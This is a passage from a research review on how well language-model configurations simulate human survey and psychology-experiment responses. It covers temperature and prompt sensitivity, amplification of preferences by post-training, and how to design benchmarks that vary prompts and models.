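Cummins compared the spread of simulated and human scores using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A distance of 1 is the full width of the scale. On the just-world scale, the average distance between simulated and human scores was 0.19, or nearly six points out of 30. Two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.05. For gut feelings, the distances were 0.07 and 0.03.

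The simulated correlations between the scales averaged 0.21, close to the human 0.26. That average is little help to a researcher who runs one configuration, who might find a strong positive relationship, a moderate negative one or none. The closest configuration was GPT-3.5 with the fuller profile, one item at a time, at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
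|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated correlation (human: 0.26) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

A correlation based on 85 simulated people has a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance. The drop from 0.24 to −0.18 is harder to attribute to chance, although Cummins picked this example after seeing the results.

Higher temperatures add randomness, which usually moves a correlation towards zero. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Raising the temperature reduced the excess correlation, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. Added randomness doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's correlation vanished at a temperature of 0.5, returned at 1 and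 turned negative at 1.5.

### Good on one criterion, poor on another

Cummins also tested whether configurations that did well on one criterion did well on the others. The two scales gave five performance measures, which form ten pairs. Six of the ten correlations were indistinguishable from zero. For example, configurations that better matched the spread of just-world scores were not reliably better at matching the spread of gut-feeling scores.

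Two of the remaining four were in the expected direction. Configurations that ordered people better on one scale tended to do so on the other (0.25), and those that ordered people better on the just-world scale also tended to match its distribution more closely (0.39). The other two were in the wrong direction. Configurations that ordered people better on the just-world scale, or matched its distribution more closely, tended to have larger errors in the correlation between the scales.

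Personal information may be part of the reason. A model given no information about the respondents can't rank them, so a fuller profile helps with ranking. But a model that answers both scales from the same stereotype of, say, a conservative may also exaggerate how closely the scales are related, as happened with the simulated people in the study by Bang and colleagues.

Newer models show the same kind of conflict. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. Writing the prompt like a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on one question but moved the overall distribution of its predictions further from the real one. Claude's average squared error also rose slightly. The agreement score, weighted kappa, can improve when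 predictions become more spread out, even if they are no more accurate. The other two models didn't show this conflict.

A simulation can also match the human distribution of answers to each question without reproducing the combinations of answers that individual people give. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one profile and measured how far each real profile was from the nearest simulated one. In the main test, all six models did worse than drawing each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. Adjusting the models' answers to match those distributions put them ahead of this baseline, but they still did worse than a standard statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

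### What the small sample weakens

Eighty-five people are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95 percent interval around the human value runs from 0.05 to 0.45, so a configuration that gave 0.40 may be no less accurate than one that gave 0.24. To estimate the noise ceiling, Cummins split the people into random halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations.

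Even that interval may be too narrow. With bell-shaped data, halves of this size would typically differ by about 0.14, so a few people with unusual scores probably have a large effect on the result.

A typical configuration recovered the relationship almost as well as 42 or 43 real people did, which undermines any claim that the simulations were especially bad at this. The comparison also shows that the ranking of configurations is unreliable. GPT-5-nano with high reasoning effort beat the human half most often, in 89 percent of the splits where a comparison was possible, even though it was given no personal information about the people it was simulating.

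The disagreement between configurations doesn't depend on the human data. The 232 usable simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, a span of 1.18. Simulated samples of 85 are noisy, but the span would have been only about 0.6 if all the configurations had shared one true correlation.

Cummins also separately analyzed configurations with a temperature of zero, where a model's answers vary little from run to run. Correlations for the 31 usable configurations covered the whole range, from −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so random sampling of answers can't account for most of the spread. However, at this setting, a model given little personal information may produce the same answer for nearly everyone. A few exceptions then determine the correlation, which could explain some of the extreme values. The analysis also excludes the reasoning models that had no temperature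 setting.

The small sample does not explain the poor match on just-world scores either. On those scores, the average configuration differed from people almost four times as much as the two halves of the human sample differed from each other.

Models agree more closely with humans when the human sample is larger, but some error remains. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them fill in another, for 139 pairs of scales. Across the pairs, simulated correlations tracked those from a panel of 2,058 people at 0.70 to 0.73, but those from samples of 40 people at only 0.53 to 0.57, so the small human samples had made the models look worse than they were. Even against the full panel, the average error was between 0.19 and 0.32, partly because the study simulated only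 40 people per pair.

Some of the 252 configurations arguably aren't reasonable in the sense that a specification curve requires. A third gave the model no personal information, which defeats the purpose of simulating particular people, and a temperature of 1.5 sometimes produced nonsense. A careful researcher would have excluded these, which might have narrowed the range. But the closest configuration used the fuller profile, and its result still fell from 0.24 to 0.00 when the temperature went from 1 to 0.5, both ordinary settings.

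### Sixty-six reruns of a published simulation

Cummins next applied the method to the ANES test from *Out of One, Many*, using 500 respondents. Four models at different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort made 11 combinations. Cummins ran each one with three prompt styles (the original interview, a narrative profile or a bulleted list) and two amounts of information, for a total of 66 configurations. The fuller version included all the person's other answers. The reduced version left out patriotism, voting, ideology and party but still included some personal information.

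For each configuration, Cummins correlated the simulated values of Cramér's V with the human ones. The original GPT-3 data scored 0.72.

| Simulation | Correlation with human pattern | Average gap in V |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 data | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Highest: GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5, narrative, fuller information | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Lowest: Llama 3.3, temperature 0, interview, reduced information | 0.23 | 0.15 |

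The median and extremes cover only 53 of the 66 configurations. The other 13 produced too few complete sets of answers to analyse, in some cases because the model refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. When Cummins removed those three from the questions to predict, all 66 became usable and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86, so the failures had not made the range look wider than it was.

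Researchers who discard such failures often don't tell readers. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 27 papers from eight leading journals. Most of the papers used models to label text. Only four explained how they turned a model's output into data, and many didn't say how they handled refusals.

The best configuration beat the correlation of 0.72 that GPT-3 achieved in the original study, but no configuration matched GPT-3's average gap of 0.05. GPT-3 may have had an advantage on the gap because its figures come from 1,782 people, which makes them less noisy.

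The top score of 0.84 is also less impressive because that configuration gave complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 people. Among configurations that gave complete answers for at least 100 people, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.78.

Chance alone pushes Cramér's V above zero. For two unrelated questions, it is roughly √[(m − 1)/n], where m is the larger number of options and n is the number of respondents. With 73 possible ages and 1,782 people, that is 0.20. In the original study, every human value involving age was between 0.18 and 0.25, and GPT-3's were between 0.18 and 0.23. The 20 comparisons involving age, out of 110, would therefore have matched well even if GPT-3's answers were unrelated to age. The effect grows as samples shrink, so if Cummins also recorded age in single years, it may have raised the top score.

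Argyle and colleagues had checked GPT-3 at three temperatures. Results at 0.7 and 1.0 were almost the same, which suggested that the finding was robust. At 0.001, GPT-3 overstated the associations and identified every respondent as white. The check didn't cover other models or prompt styles.

The configuration that did best in the political survey did poorly on the attitude scales. GPT-3.5 with full information and a temperature of 1.5 had a median score of 0.81 across the three prompt styles in the political survey (ANES). Its median error on the correlation between the just-world and gut-feelings scales was 0.41, worse than about three-quarters of the configurations.

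Strong relationships seem to hold up better than weak ones. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh tested 600 specifications with six models on three questions from the 2024 ANES. The same party was more in favour of the policy in 95, 95 and 83 percent of cases, but the size of the gap between the parties was less reliable. On the questions where the comparison was sound, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one.

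### Choosing a configuration on half the people

A researcher could try to find a good configuration by testing them against human data. Cummins tried this by splitting the human respondents into a calibration half and a confirmation half. Cummins chose the configuration that came closest to the calibration half, then checked whether it also came close to the confirmation half, which had played no part in the choice.

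For the two attitude scales, the winner was OpenAI's o4-mini with low reasoning effort, answering one scale at a time.

| Correlation between the scales | Human | Simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration half | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.003 |
| Confirmation half | 0.357 | −0.02 | 0.381 |

(The errors come from unrounded figures.)

The near-perfect match in the first row means very little. If 232 results were spread evenly between −0.40 and 0.78, one would be within 0.003 of any target in that range, even if none of the models could predict human answers. On the confirmation half, the human correlation was 0.19 higher and the simulated one 0.19 lower, so instability in the human data and in the simulation contributed about equally to the gap between them.

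Calibration worked much better for the political survey. The best configuration was again GPT-3.5 with the narrative prompt, full information and a temperature of 1.5. Its correlation with the human pattern was 0.877 on the calibration half and 0.804 on the confirmation half. The human sample was about six times as large, and the score summarised many associations instead of one, so a chance error in any single association affected the score less.

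This success calls for some caution because the winning configuration gave complete answers for fewer than 100 people. If the test used all eleven items, each half would have contained at most about 50 simulated people. The test also used a single random split in each study, and a different split could have given a different winner.

Calibration can be more stable when there are fewer settings to choose. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) used half the human respondents to select only the temperature, by matching the average and spread of answers to each question. Across four combinations of model and questionnaire, the chosen temperature averaged 1.12 to 1.20 and hardly varied between runs. But the error kept falling as the temperature rose across the range tested, so the choice may have been stable partly because most runs picked the top of the range.

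A configuration that passes such a test may still fail after a model update. When Lee and Wang compared three releases of Llama on the same people, the newest did worst on two of their three main measures.

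## Why the differences are large and irregular

New labels, a new release or a different temperature can greatly change a model's agreement with people, and the same change can move one model closer to people and another further away. The size of these shifts is easier to explain than their direction. Post-training tends to turn mild preferences into near-certain answers, which a small change can then reverse. The direction has several separate explanations. Controlled experiments have established some of them, but others rest only on correlations or are untested conjectures.

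### From a mild preference to a near-certain answer

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Let g be the gap between how strongly a model favours option A and how strongly it favours option B. The logistic function turns the gap into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The model chooses A 50 percent of the time when the gap is zero and 60 percent of the time when it is 0.4. Suppose a new wording lowers the gap by 0.6, from 0.4 to −0.2. The model now chooses A 45 percent of the time, a modest change. If post-training multiplies every gap by eight, the gap is 3.2 with the old wording and −1.6 with the new one, so the same rewording lowers the share of A choices from 96 percent to 17 percent.

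On an item where the original gap is 2.0, the rewording makes almost no difference after post-training.

| | Gap of 0.4: old / new wording | Gap of 2.0: old / new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60% / 45% | 88% / 80% |
| After post-training | 96% / 17% | over 99.9% / over 99.9% |

Amplification therefore makes a model's answers change a lot with wording on close questions and very little on lopsided ones. It can also change which model is closer to people. Suppose 80 percent of people choose A on the first item. With the old wording, the post-trained model is 16 percentage points from the human share and the original model is 20 points away. With the new wording, the post-trained model is 63 points away and the original is 35.

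The example works only if post-training multiplies the effect of the wording along with everything else. The reward formula from the study of games instead adds to the gap. Adding 2.8 to it would give 96 percent with the old wording and 93 percent with the new one, so rewording would matter less than before.

Results from real models only partly fit the idea of a single multiplier. When Oh and Demberg changed the Moral Machine prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's answers were fairly stable when the choice was between humans and pets, but close to random when it was between women and men. The example would predict this if the gap between women and men was small. But Tjuatja and colleagues found that post-training made Llama 2 models more sensitive to misspellings and less sensitive to the wordings that sway people, whereas a single multiplier would have increased both sensitivities.

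GPT-4's Moral Machine preferences, as reported by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, allow another rough check on amplification. The check uses human preference gaps in place of those of GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI has not released. GPT-4's gaps are about twice the human ones on species, group size and obeying the law, and four to five times the human ones on gender and on pedestrians versus passengers. The figures for gender and pedestrians are imprecise because the human effects are small and rounded. Amplification explains much of GPT-4's exaggeration, but on fitness GPT-4 leans the opposite way from people. Multiplying a gap by a positive number cannot reverse its direction, so something else must have set the direction on fitness.

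### Amplification in a controlled experiment

The best experimental evidence comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which controlled the models' training data. The researchers chose American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They used paraphrases of these questions to build 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models with seven or eight billion parameters.

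Every model first learned to imitate the example answers. Some then went through preference training, reinforcement learning, or both in either order, for a total of five training paths. The researchers counted how often a model's answer matched each group's majority. If Democrats supplied 70 percent of the training answers and the model matched their majority 90 percent of the time, it amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

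All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training covered. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and the effect levelled off once one side supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers.

Counting only a model's most probable answer could create this pattern by itself. If the answers to every question split 70–30, a model that learned the split perfectly would still be counted as choosing the majority answer every time. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full answer distributions, so the counting method alone doesn't explain it.

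The training path affected amplification more than the choice of model or groups did. Amplification was greatest with imitation alone and on paths that ended in preference training, and least on paths that ended in reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning has little to learn from once a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because it relies on differences in reward between answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their preferences stayed close to the mix in the training data.

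Amplification also occurs in training for reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few of the approaches a base model already has. In one controlled study it cites, reinforcement learning made a model that had learned several problem-solving strategies settle on the most accurate one.

These experiments show that post-training can amplify an imbalance. The idea that it also multiplies the effect of rewording is still a conjecture. Liu and colleagues tested how easily interventions at the time of answering could change their models' answers. Two-stage Llama models that started and ended neutral between the parties changed 21 percent of their answers under one intervention and 58 percent under another. Models that had leaned Republican from the first stage to the last changed 0 and 2 percent under the same interventions.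 The example predicts this difference if the Republican-leaning models had larger gaps, but a model can be neutral across many questions without having a small gap on each one.

### Training targets and training history

In the same experiment, the training data determined the direction of the preference. Llama models trained to imitate different mixtures of answers sided with Democrats from 0 to 99 percent of the time.

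Earlier training also affected the results, so two models can finish training on identical data and still answer differently. A second round of imitation on balanced answers brought a partisan model back to roughly neutral, but preference training on the same answers left it almost as partisan as before. A model with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to neutral. Some models never returned to neutral when their training sequence included reinforcement learning, whatever the mix of answers.

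That could explain why new releases move in both directions, as Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku did on the Moral Machine. This is a conjecture, because developers rarely publish enough about their training data to check it. Preferences can also pass from one model family to another. Liu and colleagues used Llama models to train smaller Qwen and OLMo models, which picked up the Llama models' preferences even from training material that contained no explicit opinion questions.

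*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the base model's starting probabilities also strongly affect the result, partly because training penalises moving too far from them. Suppose one base model gives an answer a probability of 60 percent and another gives it 10 percent. Under the reward formula, a reward large enough to raise the first to 95 percent would raise the second to only 58 percent, so the same training could leave two model families giving very different answers.

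Reasoning training instead targets the correct answer and can move models towards or away from people. Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced agreement with people most in experiments on language and on reasoning. They suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text and that reasoning training then overwrites them. The same shift towards correct answers makes models less like people on gambles chosen to show how people depart from maximizing expected payoff. On the Moral Machine, where no answer is correct, Takemoto found reasoning models closer to people, but nobody has shown why.

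The stage of training that causes these differences is also unclear. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of preference training or reinforcement learning in the Olmo models. They suspect that the differences come from the first stage, in which the models imitate examples.

### Labels and positions

Experiments that varied option labels and order while keeping the content fixed have clearly established that both can change a model's choices. The illustration above shows how this effect combines with amplification. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.4 in favour of A and a bias of 0.6 towards whichever option comes first.

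| | A comes first | A comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 73% | 45% | 59% |
| After post-training (gaps × 8) | over 99.9% | 17% | 58% |

If 60 percent of people choose A, both averages almost match the human figure, even though the post-trained model's answer depends mostly on the order of the options. Averaging over both orders is a standard precaution that keeps a tendency to answer by position from being mistaken for a preference. However, it can also make two near-certain, contradictory answers look like a division of opinion among people.

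Such a habit shifts a model's answers in a direction unrelated to the question, so it can raise agreement with human choices on one dataset and lower it on another.

### Famous experiments

Models are trained on text that describes many classic psychology experiments and their results. A model might therefore give a human-like answer because it recognises the experiment. To help test this, researchers can name the experiment in the prompt, or replace its familiar content with invented content that has the same structure.

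Four classic effects make good test cases:

- **Conformity:** people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer.
- **Framing:** people prefer a sure option more when the wording is about gains than when it is about losses.
- **Anchoring:** an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. An index of 0 means no pull, and 1 means that the estimate moves all the way.
- **Sunk cost:** people are more willing to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it.

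OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B gave these results:

| Effect | People | Familiar task: unnamed / named | Altered task: unnamed / named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 39% |
| Framing, in percentage points | 50 | 2 / 62 | 2 / 79 |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 1.01 |
| Sunk cost, in percentage points | 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Naming the experiment in the prompt produced conformity and framing effects that were otherwise almost absent. In some conformity trials, the model stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. The name may help the model recognize the experiment, or it may act as an instruction to behave like a typical participant. Giving the wrong name would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has yet tried it on these tasks.

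One model showed neither conformity nor framing effects on familiar tasks when the prompt didn't name the experiment. This is evidence against silent recognition, in which the textbook material alone is enough to trigger the textbook result. However, the finding covers only that model, and the framing result rests on one familiar and one altered scenario. Two Llama models showed almost no conformity even when the prompt named the experiment. With an added instruction to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46 percent of trials on the familiar task but only 4 percent on the altered one, which looks much more like memory of a particular experiment.

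The anchoring results have a simpler explanation. The familiar questions were about real quantities whose values the model had learned, so the anchor did not affect its answers. The altered questions were about invented quantities, so the anchor was the only number available. The model's average index over the four conditions is 0.49, the same as the human value, but its index was far from 0.49 in every condition.

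Gao and colleagues found that models could state the rules of the beauty contest but almost never those of the 11–20 game. This also fits the recognition account, but it is only a correlation because the two games differ in other ways.

### When the answer format hides what a model has learned

A low score can also mean that the prompt failed to get a usable answer. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models a task in which people decide which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat". The researchers prompted the post-trained models for an answer. In all 32 models, they also checked which of the two words had an internal representation (a list of numbers) closer to that of the third.

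| Qwen2.5, post-trained: match with the human majority | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted answers | 44% | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| Internal representations | 80% | 78% | 79% | 79% |

The average person matched the majority 82 percent of the time. The smallest model's internal representations matched it nearly as often, but its answers did no better than chance. Invalid answers explain little of this difference, since they made up only 4 percent of the total. All the prompted answers from Apple's OpenELM models were invalid, but their internal representations matched the human majority 77 to 81 percent of the time after post-training.

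The comparison slightly favours the internal representations, because Linhardt and colleagues report the best-performing layer of each model. Comparing words is also simpler than choosing between gambles. Still, poor answers from a small model are weak evidence that it has learned nothing about people.

Base models can fail in a similar way. Two of the plainer prompt endings that Shapira and colleagues tested cut the probability that base models put on valid answers from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

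### Why base models win some comparisons and lose others

Larger post-trained models match human choices better than their base versions do on SimBench, a 20-dataset benchmark, but base models match them better in multi-round games and on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments. The studies differ in at least three ways.

| | SimBench | Multi-round games | Psych-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains | One question and a group description | The game so far | One person's session so far |
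| Answers from base models | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Answers from post-trained models | Stated percentages | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Measure | Distance from the group's distribution | Correlation with single decisions | Probability of each person's response |
| Usually ahead | Post-trained, if large | Base | Base |

The elicitation method alone can probably reverse the SimBench result. When Hu and colleagues used token probabilities, post-trained models often scored far below zero, while base models reached almost 16.

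Amplification explains how a model can learn the right percentages and still score badly on its token probabilities. In the first section's worked example, 55, 60, 70 and 80 percent of people chose the majority option on the four items. If a post-trained model learned those shares exactly but multiplied every gap by eight, its token probabilities for the majority options would be 83 percent, 96 percent and two values above 99 percent. It would then score −76 on SimBench's scale, but would score 100 if it wrote down the shares it had learned.

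The choice of measure matters just as much. The correlation between those token probabilities and the human shares is 0.80, so the same answers would score highly in a study that used correlation.

Elicitation and measurement can't explain why post-trained models do better on lotteries and one-shot games, because Shapira and colleagues used the same methods for those tasks. The most likely reason is that those prompts contain no earlier moves, though the evidence for this is only correlational. There is also a hint of it in Psych-201, where giving models a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details changed their fit by at most about 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, perhaps because the person's earlier responses had already supplied most of the useful information.

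Model size also has opposite effects in the two studies. On SimBench, the base version is ahead in all five pairs with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the post-trained version is ahead in all six with 14 billion or more. In the games, the base models' advantage grows with size. Stated percentages may also explain this difference, though nobody has tested that. Larger models seem to be better at writing sensible percentages, and models in the games were never asked for any.

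So base models tend to be better at predicting what a person will do next from their earlier behaviour, at least through token probabilities, while large post-trained models are better at stating how a group will divide on a single question.

### What size does

Larger models usually agree more closely with people when scores are averaged over many tasks, but size is a much less reliable guide on a single task. Averaging alone can produce this difference. Suppose a larger model is 10 points better on average, but each model's score on each task also varies with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to size. The larger model would score higher 64 percent of the time on one task and 94 percent of the time on the average of 20 independent tasks.

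Some of the benefit of size comes from better answering. In the word-similarity study, size greatly improved the prompted answers but had no consistent effect on the internal representations. Better answering may also explain part of the Moral Machine trend, since small models more often choose an option by its label.

In Takemoto's study of 75 models and reasoning modes, family mattered little after accounting for size and reasoning. A typical difference between families changed a small model's distance from human choices by only about 4 percent. That estimate is rough because it is based on four families and a fifth group of all the others. It also doesn't rule out large differences between versions within a family.

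Reasoning helped small models most. If size in Takemoto's formula is in billions of parameters, as it appears to be, reasoning cuts the distance by about 31 percent at one billion parameters and 10 percent at 100 billion, and the benefit disappears at around 640 billion.

The effect of size is hard to separate from that of training, because developers often change the data and the post-training when they release a larger model. Takemoto found no effect of release date, but that doesn't rule out large effects of individual updates, because updates that bring models closer to people can cancel out updates that push them away. The release dates also cover a short period, since 95 percent of the models are from 2024 and 2025.

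Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with answers to the World Values Survey from 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Several others were close behind, and the older GPT-3.5 and Aya scored lower. The models came from different developers and generations, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

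A score of 0.86 is also less impressive than it sounds, because on a question with four ordered options, the model's answers would have to move by an average of 0.4 steps to match people's.

Agreement also depended on which country's people the model was compared with. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 against the United States and 0.79 against Egypt. Asking in the language of the country's own questionnaire improved agreement in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons. For China, it raised the eight models' average score from 0.81 to 0.84, about as much as telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person. For Germany, it also raised the average but slightly lowered GPT-5's score.

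### Factors, effects and exceptions

| Factor | Typical effect | Main exception | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Turns mild preferences into near-certain answers | Large models can still state how a divided group will split | Experiment |
| Training data and history | Set the direction of a preference | A second round of imitation can erase an earlier lean | Experiment in small models; conjecture for commercial releases |
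| Reasoning training | Moves choices between gambles towards expected payoff | Moral Machine choices are closer to people's | Correlation |
| Labels and option order | Can reverse a preference | Order barely affects commercial reasoning models on gambles | Experiment |
| Naming a famous experiment | Can bring out the textbook result | No effect on sunk cost | Experiment, mostly on one model |
| Silent recognition | Would make familiar tasks look more human-like | Conformity and framing effects almost absent when unnamed | Conjecture |
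| Elicitation method | Stated percentages suit post-trained models | Small models often state poor percentages | Experiment |
| Earlier choices in the prompt | Favour base models | Many Qwen base models also win on single lotteries | Correlation |
| Size | Improves agreement on broad averages | Llama 3 8B was closer to people than Llama 2 70B on multilingual dilemmas | Correlation |
| New release | Can move agreement either way | The largest Llamas barely moved on the Moral Machine | Correlation |

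## What this means for benchmarks of model behaviour

Every factor in that table can differ between two benchmark results for the same model, so a score describes one configuration on one set of items. A claim about the model itself requires similar results with other reasonable prompts and elicitation methods. A claim about a model family also requires similar results across several sizes and releases.

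### What each claim requires

Benchmarks of ability have a similar problem with their questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates two kinds of accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for all similar questions. The same distinction applies to prompts and models.

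| Claim | What the benchmark has to vary |
|---|---|
| This configuration matches people on these items | Nothing |
| This model matches people on these items | Prompts and elicitation methods |
| This model matches people on this kind of question | Items as well |
| This family matches people on this kind of question | Sizes and releases as well |

Claims about families are the hardest to support. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026), ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families played shoppers who might buy sneakers or boots. Within both families, the preference for sneakers over boots rose and fell irregularly with model size. At eight billion parameters, the Mistral model preferred sneakers and the Qwen model preferred boots. A benchmark with three or four models per family can report what those models did, but it has too few models to predict what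 the next release will do.

### Splitting up the variation

Suppose a benchmark scores every model with every prompt. Each score is a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + residual

A leaderboard is meant to estimate the model part. The prompt part raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it cancels out when two models are compared on the same prompts. The interaction is a prompt's extra effect on one model. For example, telling models that the 11–20 game mattered to the user's career brought Llama 3 8B closer to human choices but moved Llama 3 70B further away. The residual covers everything else, including the choice of items and random variation between runs.

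If the interaction has a standard deviation of σ and both models get the same P independent prompts, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is √(2σ²/P), ignoring the residual. The factor of 2 is there because each model has its own interaction. If σ is 6 points, the standard error with one prompt is √72, or about 8.5 points.

| Prompts | Standard error of the difference | Chance that a model 5 points better scores lower |
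|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 20% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3% |

Averaging over prompts makes a comparison of two models much more precise only if the prompts are independent. If ten prompts are close paraphrases whose interactions with the models correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points instead of 2.7. Comparing scores from two studies with different prompts is also less precise, because the effect a prompt has on all models no longer cancels out. If that effect has a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error with one prompt per model rises from 8.5 to 10.2 points.

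Adding items doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the residual for a single item has a standard deviation of 40 points.

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt | 8.9 |
| 5,000 items, one prompt | 8.5 |
| 500 items, split among ten prompts | 3.7 |

The last design makes no more calls to the models than the first. A larger test with one prompt can be misleading, because its confidence interval gets narrower without getting more accurate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing had three other models judge the same answers with five prompts and used the average over all of them as the target. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95 percent interval from one judge and one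 prompt contained the target only 78 percent of the time, less often than with 100 matches.

Real interactions between models and their test setup can be large enough to affect comparisons. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well AI agents work at a computer's command line, each model runs inside a harness that supplies its instructions and tools. Messing estimated a model-by-harness standard deviation of 3.5 points, which alone gives a comparison of two models on one harness a standard error of about 5 points. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate once the intervals included uncertainty from the harness.

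### Why repeating a prompt helps little

Many studies check reliability by running the same prompt several times, but repeats can't remove an error that is the same in every run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated ratings of English learners' writing. Five runs of one configuration agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Reliability fell to 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable raters. Five repeats raised it only to 0.78, but four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of the errors, so the figures are only illustrative.

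Such an error can also produce apparent differences where none exist. Helm and Priebe split 50 wordings of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested whether simulated shoppers preferred one half. Both halves described the same product, so a valid test at the 5 percent level should find a difference about 5 percent of the time. With 50 shoppers, five wordings per side and five repeats, a standard test found a difference in 35 to 71 percent of trials for nine of the ten models, while the tenth model always answered "yes". The test assumes the shoppers are independent, but a wording that makes one simulated shopper keener tends to affect the others in the same way.

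The proposed solution is to treat the wording as the unit of analysis. The researcher averages over shoppers to get one difference per wording, then randomly flips the signs of these differences to see how large an average difference could arise by chance. This test kept false positives near 5 percent. It also detected real preferences more often when the same number of trials covered more wordings with fewer repeats. With 50 shoppers, it detected the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model's preference every time with 20 wordings and five repeats, but only 49 percent of the time with five wordings and 20 repeats.

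Part of that gain is an artifact of the small sample. Five differences have only 32 possible patterns of signs, so even if all five have the same sign, the exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The test needs at least six wordings to reach the 5 percent level.

### Which prompts belong in the average

A score averaged over several prompts can mislead if one of them is faulty. When Messing tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, differences among four prompts accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt, which Messing excluded, did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Including that prompt and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70 percent, making the models look extremely sensitive to wording when the cause was a missing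 instruction.

Kishore recommends fixing the scoring criteria first, varying only features that shouldn't matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Messing's rule is similar but fixes the answer format, which Kishore allows to vary. When a benchmark measures agreement with human choices, a small test on people is a better check than expert opinion, because only people's choices can show whether a rewording matters.

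Before seeing any scores, researchers should also set a rule for excluding broken prompts, for example by requiring 95 percent valid answers from most models. Otherwise, they could drop the prompts that hurt a favoured model. If real users would write an excluded prompt, its results belong in a separate table.

It also matters whether a benchmark averages a model's answers across prompts before scoring them, or scores each prompt separately and averages the scores. Suppose 60 percent of people choose option A, and a model chooses it 100 percent of the time with one prompt and 20 percent with another. Its average answer is 60 percent, which matches people exactly, but it is off by 40 percentage points with each prompt. Averaging the answers suits a researcher who will combine prompts the same way to make a forecast, but someone whose users will each write one prompt needs the average of the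 scores.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

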